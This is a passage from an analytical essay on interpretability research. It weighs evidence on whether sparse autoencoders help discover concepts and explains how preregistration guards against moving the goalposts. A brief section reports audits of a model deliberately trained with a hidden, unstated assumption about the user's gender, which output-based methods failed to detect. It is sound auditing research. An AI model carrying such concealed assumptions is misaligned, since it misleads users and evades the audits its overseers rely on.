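Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Given unlimited training data, the best classifier on the raw activations must therefore do at least as well as the best one on the latents. This is true for every SAE, and it would be true even if classifiers trained on the latents had performed better in practice.

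Information loss explains less than it seems to, however. With limited data, a classifier can do better on a simpler input that has lost some information, and Kantamneni and colleagues hoped to see this with SAEs. The loss also harms discovery, since nobody can find a concept in the latents if the SAE did not keep it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, show that SAEs tend to detect only some of the concepts in a model's activations, depending on assumptions built into their design. So although information loss is a reason to prefer raw activations for detection, it does not justify preferring SAEs for discovery.

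The argument about checking is better. Suppose a latent for surprise misses 40% of the headlines that express surprise. It may still be good enough as a source of ideas, because a researcher who notices that headlines where it fires get more clicks can then have every headline labeled for surprise and test the idea on those labels, without relying on the latent. Unreliable latents directly harm detection and steering, but in discovery a later step can catch many of their errors.

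That step catches false discoveries but not missed ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who tested the label would reject it and never learn about the real pattern. The argument supports using SAEs to suggest hypotheses, as long as somebody tests them, but it doesn't support relying on SAEs to find everything important, for example in a safety audit, where a missed concept may be the one that matters.

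A skeptic can also object that Peng and colleagues drew their line around results they already knew. They had three kinds of negative result (detection, steering and unlearning) and two positive ones. Suppose someone considers a property that has nothing to do with success, and that each of the five results has it with even odds. The property separates the negative results from the positive ones with probability 2/32, or 1/16. If the person tries ten such properties, the chance that at least one fits is

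1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

So a clean separation of five results is weak evidence by itself, because other ways of dividing them would fit nearly as well. For instance, the negative results came from SAEs trained on general text, whereas the hypothesis work used an SAE trained on the dataset under study. If that difference explains its success, a general SAE should do badly at discovery too.

The line is also less clear than it looks, because Kantamneni and colleagues did test discovery. One of their datasets mixed texts by people with texts by ChatGPT, and a latent that fires mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. They investigated and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Nobody had specified this concept, and the SAE led them to it. They then ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text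 and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. Because they already knew the answer by then, this shows that the baseline could have led them to the flaw in the dataset, but perhaps not that it would have.

They found something similar in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE latent did not match some of the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences. These cases are some evidence that SAEs can help with discovery, but they also show that simple methods can compete with SAEs at it.

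Some tasks are neither purely detection nor purely discovery. In Sam Marks's example of a profession classifier that relied on gender, the researchers knew the concept but had no labeled data that isolated it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAEs to discover signs of AI-written text and then builds classifiers from those signs, so it involves both discovery and detection.

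### The commitment

Peng and colleagues do not name a result that would count against their position. They discuss falsifiability, but they mean that a researcher can test each discovered concept. Even if ninety of a hundred hypotheses from an SAE failed, all of them would be falsifiable in this sense. Testing the claim that SAEs are especially powerful tools for discovery requires comparing them with other ways of finding hypotheses.

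Their discussion of opposing views makes the position still harder to refute. They argue that even readers who doubt that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the results would still agree that SAE research holds promise. If SAEs lose at detection, the distinction explains it, and if they start to win, that is a further reason for optimism, so no result on known concepts could count against SAEs.

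The position paper could easily have included a commitment to withdraw its claim if, on new datasets, a language model with the same budget found just as many hypotheses that held up on fresh data. The hypothesis work already included suitable metrics. A position paper is allowed to be one-sided, and few in the field include such a commitment, but without one, readers have to decide for themselves how much the later results should count.

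### How SAEs have done at discovery

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe each one. On artificial datasets with known answers, Movva and colleagues beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1 score. On real datasets, they found about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses, using 10 to 100 times less compute than recent methods based on language models.

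In one comparison, they left out the SAE and selected directly from the text representations. The full method did better, so the SAE seems to contribute something. This is good early evidence, but it comes from the people who built the method, and it is among the results the position paper set out to explain.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one general SAE for several kinds of data analysis. An earlier version of the work appeared in August 2025 as *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. They fed texts to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,000 labeled latents fired on each text. To compare two datasets, they looked for latents that fired on many more texts in one than in the other. Most of their examples compared answers from different chatbots. They found, for instance,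 that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

A judge model checked each proposed difference. The differences the SAE proposed were bigger than those proposed by two methods based on language models. Those methods also cost two to eight times as much. Much of the saving comes from reusing the recorded latents in every later comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also planted odd correlations, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, in ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered these correlations, while a language model that read the collection in ten different orders found them only some of the time. This result is more informative than the chatbot comparisons because the researchers knew the right answers. It also counts against the suspicion that an SAE can discover something only if it was trained on the dataset being studied. However,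 Jiang and colleagues built the language-model baselines themselves, and Kantamneni and colleagues had shown how much a better baseline can change a result.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues built a better baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026). For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers. The method then groups similar differences and summarizes each group as a hypothesis. The paper compares this baseline with a modified version of Jiang and colleagues' method.

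They also changed the metric. Jiang and colleagues had scored a hypothesis by how much more often one model showed the behavior. Kempf and colleagues objected that this combines two things, how often the behavior appears in either model (frequency, f) and how often the hypothesis then names the right model (accuracy, a). In their terms, the difference is

f × a − f × (1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

A behavior that appears in 10% of answers, and always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. That is a real peculiarity of one model, but it gets the same score as a behavior that appears in every answer and in the predicted model only 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. This objection to the score holds whichever method wins. Kempf and colleagues also measured frequency and accuracy on 500 prompts that neither method had seen, which makes the test harder for both.

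Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally accurate and their hypotheses applied about equally often, but the language model's hypotheses were more abstract. When a new version of a Gemini model began to use more tables, the language-model method reported tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. In another pair, only the language-model method detected that one model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract hypotheses are not always better, and they recommend SAEs for low-level details such as formatting. They did not score the methods on cost, so the SAE method may still be cheaper. But the reported advantage of SAEs in finding bigger differences now looks like another early gain against a weak baseline.

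One of the pairs included a model that another team had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this assumption, which hardly ever showed in the answers to these prompts. The failure therefore shows a limit of any method that analyzes only a model's output text, including an SAE attached to a separate reader model, and doesn't favor either method.

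*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP, a method that requires no training. HARP gives a language-model agent a database of 26 million activations from the model under study, each stored with its surrounding text. For a given activation, the agent retrieves the most similar ones, proposes a concept they share, and builds a direction for it. The agent then subtracts that direction from the activation and repeats the search with the remainder.

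In July 2026, they reported that HARP beat SAEs on every task they tried. To test discovery, they gave each method the average activation for a passage and had it list five main concepts. HARP's lists covered the passages' main concepts better than the SAEs' lists did, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 in the headline comparison. On ten known concepts from AxBench, HARP's AUROC for detection was 0.892, against 0.704 for SAEs, and its steering score was 0.20, against 0.02.

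The discovery result has a weakness on one of its two datasets, a set of summaries of bills from the US Congress. HARP's original database contained so few legal texts that it found nothing close to the bills' subject matter. Balasubramanian and Feizi then added legal documents, none of them from the test set, and performance recovered. They disclose this and fairly describe easy extension as an advantage. But they changed HARP after seeing it perform poorly on this dataset and made no comparable change to the SAE. They used a general SAE, whereas Movva and colleagues had trained one on each dataset. The comparison on the other dataset, short Wikipedia passages, does not have the problem of the added documents.

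The task also differs, since HARP described one passage at a time, whereas Movva and colleagues designed their method to find concepts that predict an outcome across a whole dataset. The result is decent evidence that a general SAE is not the best tool for describing an activation, but weaker evidence about its use for generating hypotheses.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested models with a hidden assumption about the user's gender, including the kind on which both of Kempf and colleagues' methods had failed. HARP identified the assumed gender from the activations 94% of the time, and the SAE did so 72% of the time. But HARP was looking specifically for gender, and the SAE reached 72% only after the researchers discarded every latent whose label did not mention gender. Without that filter, it did no better than chance. The activations contained the information, but the researchers had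 to specify what to look for, so the task was again to detect a known concept.

These four studies of discovery use largely different metrics, and none of the methods they introduced or improved came out clearly behind. That is a good reason to compare the methods on a metric that all the competing groups accept beforehand, though it doesn't show that anyone chose a metric unfairly.

### The verdict

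Peng and colleagues explicitly replaced the goal. Their reply does not support the old claim that SAEs are good detectors or steering tools, and anyone who cites it for that purpose is moving the goalposts.

**Timing.** The evidence is mixed. They were working on discovery too early to have chosen it to avoid the negative results, but they proposed it as the main purpose of SAEs after they knew where SAEs had succeeded and failed. Only studies whose results they had not yet seen can test that proposal.

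The paper makes a sound case for judging discovery separately, mainly because researchers can check a discovered concept without relying on the SAE. But the paper does not show that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains why SAEs failed.

**Commitment.** The reply fails this criterion, since it names no result at discovery that would count against SAEs.

The change of goal is therefore justified, but there is not yet strong evidence that SAEs are especially good at the new goal. They can be a useful, low-compute way to search a large collection of texts for hypotheses, provided someone tests the hypotheses afterwards and also tries a language model on the same data. An auditor should not take an SAE's failure to find a hidden behavior as evidence that the behavior is absent.

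## What preregistration does and how well it has worked

Peng and colleagues did not say when they had settled on discovery as the right test for SAEs, or which result they would have accepted as a failure. A dated plan could have shown both. Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, metrics and analysis before seeing the results, and filing them with a third party that records the date. Psychologists mostly use two websites, the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, while medical researchers enter their trials in public registries.

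### What a plan can and cannot prevent

Researchers can move the goalposts without noticing. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, imagine a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, sees a benefit on one of five health measures, and decides that this measure was the most relevant one. Hindsight can make that choice feel like the original prediction. A dated plan lets the researcher and everyone else check what the prediction was. Researchers can still change the plan or explore, and readers can see which parts of the study came after it.

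A registered report adds peer review before the study starts. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 300 journals now offer this format, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013. Later changes to the plan have to be minor, and an editor must approve them. Researchers can add exploratory analyses, but they can't base their main conclusions on them.

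| Way of moving the goalposts | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a metric with a better result | Readers can detect it by comparing the paper with the plan | Reviewers make that comparison before publication |
| Leaving a failed study unpublished | No protection | The journal has promised to publish, though authors can still withdraw |
| Picking a flattering metric in advance | No protection | Reviewers may object before the study starts |
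| Running the study first and registering it afterwards | No protection | Riskier for the authors, since reviewers often want a different design |
| Announcing after a failure that the metric was wrong | Readers can see that the team once accepted the metric | Readers can see that the reviewers accepted it too |

Preregistering a metric does not make it valid. A team could preregister reconstruction error, report it faithfully, and still learn little about whether a sparse autoencoder's latents match concepts. A preregistered plan mainly helps readers check whether the team chose the metric before seeing the results. It shows a commitment only if the team also wrote down which result would count as a failure.

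Ordinary preregistration also depends on somebody reading the plan. According to Binney and colleagues, few if any journals require reviewers to read it, even for papers with a preregistration badge. AsPredicted lets researchers keep a plan private forever, so a team could register 20 tests of a useless method, expect about one to succeed by chance, and publish only that one, with its genuine preregistration. For this reason, Nosek and colleagues want researchers to report the outcome of every planned analysis.

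### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

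None of the earlier teams had registered their trials before publication, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin suspect the earlier teams could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that benefit as the main result, the success rate might have stayed near its old level.

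The comparison is observational, and registration began exactly when the later period did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked several possibilities. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

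Their figures on deaths give another reason for caution. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths from any cause found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that this difference was not statistically significant. But researchers have little freedom in how they define death, so if the decline is real, it suggests that the later treatments also added less benefit. The 12 trials with other positive outcomes are better evidence about registration, because they show directly how much room researchers would have had to switch outcomes without it.

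### Positive results in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Binney and colleagues report that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The 96% would be suspicious even without the comparison. If researchers published every test, the share of positive results would be

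positive share = t × power + (1 − t) × α

where t is the share of hypotheses that are true, power is the chance of detecting a true effect, and α is the chance of a false positive. Even if every hypothesis were true, the positive share could not exceed the power, so an honest 96% would require studies that almost never miss a real effect. Few psychology studies are large enough for that. *Cortex* requires registered reports to have 90% power with α at 2%. If all 71 had met that standard, a positive share of 44% would mean that about 48% of the hypotheses were true, which is believable.

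Some of the gap probably has other causes. Researchers may save registered reports for risky ideas, since they can publish even if the idea fails, and those who choose the format may already be more careful. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, which people often attempt because they doubt the original result. Half of the other 30 supported the hypothesis, still far below 96%. The format also attracts different kinds of research. Binney and colleagues found that only one of 62 registered reports accepted at *Cortex* over five years studied people with a neurological or similar condition, compared with nearly half of the journal's ordinary papers in 2022.

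A registered report combines a plan, an early review and a promise to publish, so these figures don't show what the plan does alone. Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants instead of 116. The percentages are not fully comparable, because the first covers planned hypotheses and the second covers nearly every result in a paper, including minor ones. Still, they are no evidence that filing a plan is enough to stop researchers from selecting favorable results. The comparison is also observational, because researchers chose whether to preregister.

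### Departures from the plan

The record may be weak partly because researchers often don't follow their plans. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. One study disclosed all its departures, and nine disclosed none. Nosek and colleagues cite similar findings by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, who compared published papers with the original study plans. About 40% of the papers left out at least one experimental condition, and 70% left out at least one outcome. These samples are small or specialized, but the findings agree with the COMPare team's findings in medical trials.

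Departing from a preregistration can also improve a study. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Daniël Lakens judges each change by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the severity of the test, which is Mayo's term for how likely the test was to expose a false claim. Suppose a team plans to score a detector on 1,000 texts and then discovers that 200 were also in the training data. Removing those texts makes the test harder and the score more meaningful. If the team instead removes 200 texts on which its detector did badly and calls them atypical, the test becomes easier to pass.

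Lakens discusses five reasons researchers may need to depart from a plan: an unforeseen event, a mistake in the plan, missing information in the plan, a violated statistical assumption, and evidence that an auxiliary assumption was false. The last is the Duhem problem again, so the team needs evidence other than the disappointing result that the assumption was false.

In *Best Laid Plans* (2024), Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton offer a standard way to report departures from a preregistered plan, based partly on a survey of 34 journal editors. Researchers fill in a table with the original wording, what they did instead, why and when they made the change, whether they had seen the data by then, and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. Researchers who change a metric should also report the score on the planned one.

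Researchers can avoid some departures from a preregistered plan by planning for them. Nosek and colleagues suggest a decision tree, which might specify one statistical test if the data follow a normal distribution and another if they don't. A team can also scramble the data to inspect the range of values without learning which condition did better. A decision tree can be biased, for example if its steps are to try one exclusion rule after another until the result is significant, but critics can find that bias in the public plan.

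### A retracted paper on replicability

Even leading advocates of preregistration can present an unplanned measure as a planned one. Nosek, who heads the organization behind the Open Science Framework, coauthored *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023). Protzko and colleagues studied 16 effects, reported that 86% of their replications succeeded, and attributed this to rigorous methods, including large samples and preregistration. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large project published in *Nature* in 2026, reports successful replications for 151 of 274 earlier claims, or 55%.

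The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared it with the project's public files, and their *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* reports that the replicability analyses were not in the plan. The project had originally set out to test whether effects fade merely because scientists investigate them. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) describes their objection to the paper's causal claim. All the studies in the project used the rigorous methods, so there was no comparison group without them.

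Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, reviewed the paper during the journal's investigation and describes what she found in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The paper used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from the pilot studies and sometimes for effects from the later confirmatory ones. It also claimed preregistrations for the pilots, but she could find only a handful. In an earlier post, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), she noted that the critics listed three ways the paper's measure of replicability differed from previous definitions.

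*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the problems. The researchers disputed some of the objections and planned to submit a new version. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that the problems were real, but said that many papers with the same problems are never retracted.

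The retraction means that readers can't treat the 86% as a confirmed prediction, because the researchers chose the measure after seeing the data. It does not show that rigorous methods fail to improve replicability. The public plan made the switch detectable, but it went unnoticed until two critics read the plan. Peer reviewers had complained about missing details on the pilots, but the journal published the paper anyway.

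### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually guard against flattering results by keeping a test set, data they use only once, after building the model. They can still choose the metric after seeing some results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about sharing on social media. A model can be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 shares, mostly because very few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish the first as a success without misusing the test set.

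Hofman, Hullman and colleagues propose a two-part plan. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the metrics and the baselines. Before opening the test set, they record the finished model, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list any changes to the first part. They can change the metric between the two parts as long as they report the change.

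They tried the template on six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. Each student used it while building a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey answers, then discussed it in an interview. Several needed reminders to commit to choices they had left open. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data, which the template is meant to prevent. One of them wanted to be free to adopt a better metric later if it "justifies how the model performs", which is close to a definition of moving the goalposts. Five of the six saw benefits in the template. The study had no comparison group and left out the question about baselines, so it shows that people can use most of the template but not that using it makes their results more reliable.

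*Preregistering NLP research* (2021) makes a similar proposal for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. It found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared their own plans. It suggests different questions for different kinds of work. For an error analysis, for instance, researchers should say in advance which errors they expect and how they will sample the outputs, so that they don't just pick memorable examples.

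NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues point out that these were closer to registered reports, because reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments. This format offers more protection but requires qualified reviewers, while ordinary preregistration only requires someone to record the date.

Gundersen, writing in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found none that offered registered reports. He rejected two possible justifications, that AI research is mostly theoretical and that it is already rigorous. He and a colleague had earlier found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, and other researchers had failed to reproduce many published improvements. He could not build a case against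 registered reports, although he thinks they suit only experiments that test a hypothesis.

### Objections

Many researchers say they can't preregister because they don't yet know what they are looking for. *Preregistering NLP research* quotes Gelman and Eric Loken on their own applied work: "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." That is a good reason not to require a plan for exploratory work, and advocates of preregistration don't require one. Researchers can explore one part of their data, then write down what they expect to find in the rest before looking at it. One student in Hofman's study worried that the template would have ruled out an earlier project that produced insights about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but then realized that the project had been exploratory and hadn't needed a plan.

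A harder objection to answer is that, in a field with little theory, a plan may just fix arbitrary choices in advance. *Preregistering NLP research* concedes that it may be reasonable to develop theories first. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position because they disagree about what their metrics should measure. But researchers can still agree on a test without agreeing on theory. Nosek and colleagues describe two collaborators who expect opposite results and settle on one design and analysis beforehand. That makes it hard for either to dismiss the metric if the result goes against them.

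Delay is a practical problem for registered reports. Gundersen notes that they add a round of review, that researchers with a new idea want to publish it before anyone else does, and that most AI conferences have a single deadline. Ordinary preregistration avoids this delay. Teams that run many similar experiments can reuse one plan and record only what changes each time. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan in the project's code repository, where researchers already record dated versions of their work. Also filing a copy with an outside registry would be safer, because people who control a repository can often rewrite its history.

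The most serious objection to preregistration in machine learning is that experiments are often quick and easy to repeat. A psychologist who secretly ran a study before registering it would have to recruit hundreds of people twice, but a researcher with a trained model can run an experiment in an hour, see that it works, register it, and run it again. The second run, on the same model and data, will give nearly the same answer, so the date on the plan is very weak evidence that the plan came before the results. *Preregistering NLP research* acknowledges that nothing can fully prevent this kind of fraud.

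Honest researchers can benefit from experiments that are easy to rerun. Nosek and colleagues advise them to treat every first run as exploratory, then register the design and analysis of anything interesting and repeat it. The repeat must use data that could give a different result. Researchers should also state what they have already seen. The review platform Peer Community in Registered Reports sorts this prior exposure into six levels. At the top level, the data do not exist yet. At the lowest, the researchers have seen enough of the key variables to answer their question but have not run the planned analysis, and they must take strict precautions, such as using a much more demanding statistical threshold. A team that has already run its planned analysis on the data does not qualify at any level.

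## How to preregister an interpretability study

To preregister an interpretability study, a team first explores, then states its claim, fixes the test, and writes down what each result would mean. It files this plan before running the test on held-out material, then reports any departures from the plan. Several small teams followed most of these steps in 2026 and published their failed predictions, which are a good guide to where such plans go wrong.

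### Explore on one set of material and hold back another

Researchers usually have to look inside a model before they can predict anything specific about it, such as which layer matters, so they should set aside some texts, training runs or models before they start.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) split their material this way. They collected solutions to determinants and integration by parts in which one of five language models had done the arithmetic correctly but written one plus or minus sign wrong, and asked where in the network the wrong sign arose. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, find a direction in the activations that corresponds to "minus", and set the pass marks. Then they fixed six predictions per model and tested them on 2,253 new cases.

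In all five models, most of the wrong signs arose in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting the minus direction there turned 93% of Llama's wrong minus signs into plus signs on integration by parts, but only about 4% of Phi-4's, even though Phi-4's errors were the easiest to locate. The researchers had predicted the failure in Phi-4 before scoring the new cases.

Of the 29 scored predictions, 23 came true. Three of the predictions for Phi-4 were that the intervention would do almost nothing, so 23 correct predictions don't mean that the intervention worked 23 times. The 93% comes from only 14 cases. The new cases came from the same five models and the same kinds of problem, so they test whether the findings were luck, but not whether the findings apply to other models.

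A claim about training should be tested on new training runs. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned a rule and then lost it. After "Sue cried because", one model correctly preferred "she" 94% of the time by step 925. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. For each setting, they trained three models from different random seeds to study. For the main settings, they also trained three more, which they say they have never evaluated. They will score these once, in a later replication. They also ruled out adding seeds after seeing a verdict.

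Readers have to trust that nobody has looked at the sealed models, since one training run takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor. But the short training time also lets a skeptic easily train new ones.

### State the claim and fix the test

The claim should specify the capability, the models it covers, and what the method should outperform. "Our SAE finds meaningful latents" specifies none of these. The team then writes down the metric as a formula, the baselines, the smallest difference that would matter, and the amount of data. It should also set a tuning budget, which is the number of settings it may try for each method, because a method tuned over 200 settings will often beat an equally good one tuned over five. The metric must also meet the standards of measurement theory.

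The details depend on the method:

| | Probe | SAE | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to fix | Layer, tokens it reads, number of training examples | Layer, number of latents, sparsity, training text, rule for picking latents | Unit (head or neuron), maximum size, search method |
| Metric | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Score on a named task | Faithfulness, with the full ablation procedure |
| Baselines | Word counts; the same probe on a model with random weights | Linear probe that sees the same tokens; partly random SAE | Random circuit of equal size; another task's circuit |
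| Validity check | Shuffled labels give chance accuracy | The same pipeline recovers known features from artificial data | The whole model can do the task |

For SAEs, the plan should also include a rule for dead latents, which never fire. Korznikov and colleagues excluded these when they computed automated interpretability scores. This hardly mattered because at most 1% of their latents were dead, but an SAE with many dead latents could look much better if its makers decided afterwards to exclude them.

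*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) shows how to choose a threshold and a sample size. Holonomy is measured here as how far a pair of directions turns when carried around a tiny loop in activation space, relative to the loop's area. Richards predicted that in Gemma 2 2B, planes through two active latents would have more holonomy than planes through one active and one inactive latent. He set 25% as the smallest increase that would matter, and chose 390 starting points to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

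The result was in the opposite direction. Planes through two active latents had about 26% less holonomy, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 36% less.

Before collecting the main data, Richards noticed that he had estimated the natural variation at the wrong point in the network. He corrected the estimate using only pilot data he had set aside, recalculated the sample size, and froze the plan again. A team that has used all its material for exploration can't make this correction without touching the test data.

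However, the plan did not settle what the metric measures. After freezing the plan, Richards ran a check and found that distortion in the transport around the loop accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between the two kinds of plane. The prediction clearly failed, but nobody yet knows whether the failure is evidence about meaning, and Richards doesn't claim that it is.

### Add checks that can void a result

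A validity check tests whether the measuring instrument works, and a result counts only if the check succeeds. Without one, a team with a broken instrument may record a failure or success that is not evidence for or against its claim.

Li and Sreedhar voided a verdict if the metric failed its own preconditions or if an intervention damaged skills it should have left alone. To test whether a rule survives because the training text supports it, they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in part of the text. When they changed 64.5% of the cases, the model lost the rule in all three runs, as they had predicted. But in two of the runs it also got worse at an unrelated rule, choosing between "a" and "an", so they declared the result unscoreable instead of counting it as a success.

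Of their 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. The pass rate is 65% if we leave out the unscoreable ones and 52% if we count them. Teams should report both figures, because declaring bad results unscoreable can raise the first but not the second.

Their study also shows why a team should test its instruments before freezing them. They counted the evidence for each rule in the training text to predict which rules would survive, and both of their predictions about the ranking failed. They then found that their counter had missed every girl's name in the web text, because it recognized only names that the model stores as a single token. A trial run on a sample of that text would probably have revealed this. They were right to still record both predictions as failures, because they had no check in place that would have voided them.

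Such a check overturned an attractive result in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu studied model merging, which combines two specialized versions of a model by adding both sets of weight changes to the original. Researchers often judge a merge by its interference, the part of the merged model's activations that is more than the sum of the two separate changes. Zhu found that the amount of interference each layer creates was almost the same for every pair of tasks, so it looked like a universal constant. But when Zhu repeated the calculation at higher numerical precision, 75% to 90% of the measured interference turned out to be rounding error.

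Zhu had decided in advance how to interpret this check and had estimated a 55% chance that the signal was real. The later tests, which used the more precise numbers, gave evidence against the metric itself. Completely removing the interference did not repair merged models that had broken down.

A validity check should test the measuring instrument and not the favored method. Suppose a team will count a failure by its SAE only if the SAE reconstructs the test texts well. Poor reconstruction is one way an SAE can fail, so the team would be excusing a failure the study was supposed to detect.

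### Decide what each result will mean

Richards allowed four verdicts. A prediction is corroborated if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, falsified if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive if the interval contains it. It is undefined if no fair comparison is possible. A prediction about three kinds of plane was undefined because random planes differed too much in magnitude from the others for him to match them.

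This rule applies "falsified" too broadly. Richards also predicted that holonomy would rise with magnitude, and although the interval he found included zero, that prediction received the same verdict as the one whose result was reversed. The rule also has no threshold for reversals. Richards describes the reduction as material, but the equivalent of "25% more" in the other direction is "20% less", and his interval includes reductions as small as 14%. The direction is clear, but the reduction may not be large enough to matter by his own standard.

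A prediction with two parts causes a similar problem. Zhu's original study had fourteen frozen predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three "split", meaning that the general claim held but the numbers were wrong. For instance, Zhu predicted that layers would mostly pass interference along and that each would create only 4% to 8% of it. They did mostly pass it along, but each created 12.6% on average. Read strictly, that prediction failed. It would have been better to register the two parts separately, as Zhu did with another pair of predictions, where the direction was right but the size was wrong.

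Validity checks could also have changed the tally. One of the seven successful predictions was that even very unusual pairs of tasks would show the same amount of newly created interference. This appears to be the quantity that was mostly rounding error, so the prediction would probably have been unscoreable under Li and Sreedhar's rules.

Zhu also recorded a confidence for each prediction, which lets readers see how surprising the results were. Nine predictions had a numerical confidence and a clear outcome. Their confidences averaged 59%, and five of the nine (56%) were correct. Nine predictions are too few to judge calibration, but Zhu evidently did not choose safe ones to improve the score.

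A team can go further and write in advance the sentences it will publish. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, did this for a small model that answers questions about cause and effect. The model often mistakes a correlation for a cause, although its activations contain the right information. Xun located this information and showed that transplanting activations there restored, on average, 89% of the desired change in behavior. He then built a detector for when the model needed correction. It had looked fine in calibration, but in the test it missed all 2,400 answers that needed correcting. The plan already contained a statement for this outcome, so Xun could not describe the test afterwards as a pilot.

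A team that uses its prewritten sentences can still claim more elsewhere in the paper. Xun also tried correcting every answer, without the detector, by adding a direction to the activations. The error, which had to fall below 0.08, went from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength. He tested only two ways of constructing the direction, and the error was still falling at the highest strength he tried, yet he concludes that no linear direction at that place in the network would be enough. The team should therefore write the abstract's wording in advance as well.

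### File the plan where others can date it

All these teams kept their own records, and most saved their plans in a code repository. Xun also published a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These records are weak evidence of when the plans were written, since a repository's owner can rewrite its history. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but they show when the file existed only if someone outside the team received the hash at the time. Xun used MD5, but people have long been able to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a newer standard such as SHA-256 is better.

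*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models that exchange messages, describes its dated hashes as "local records, not a third-party registry".

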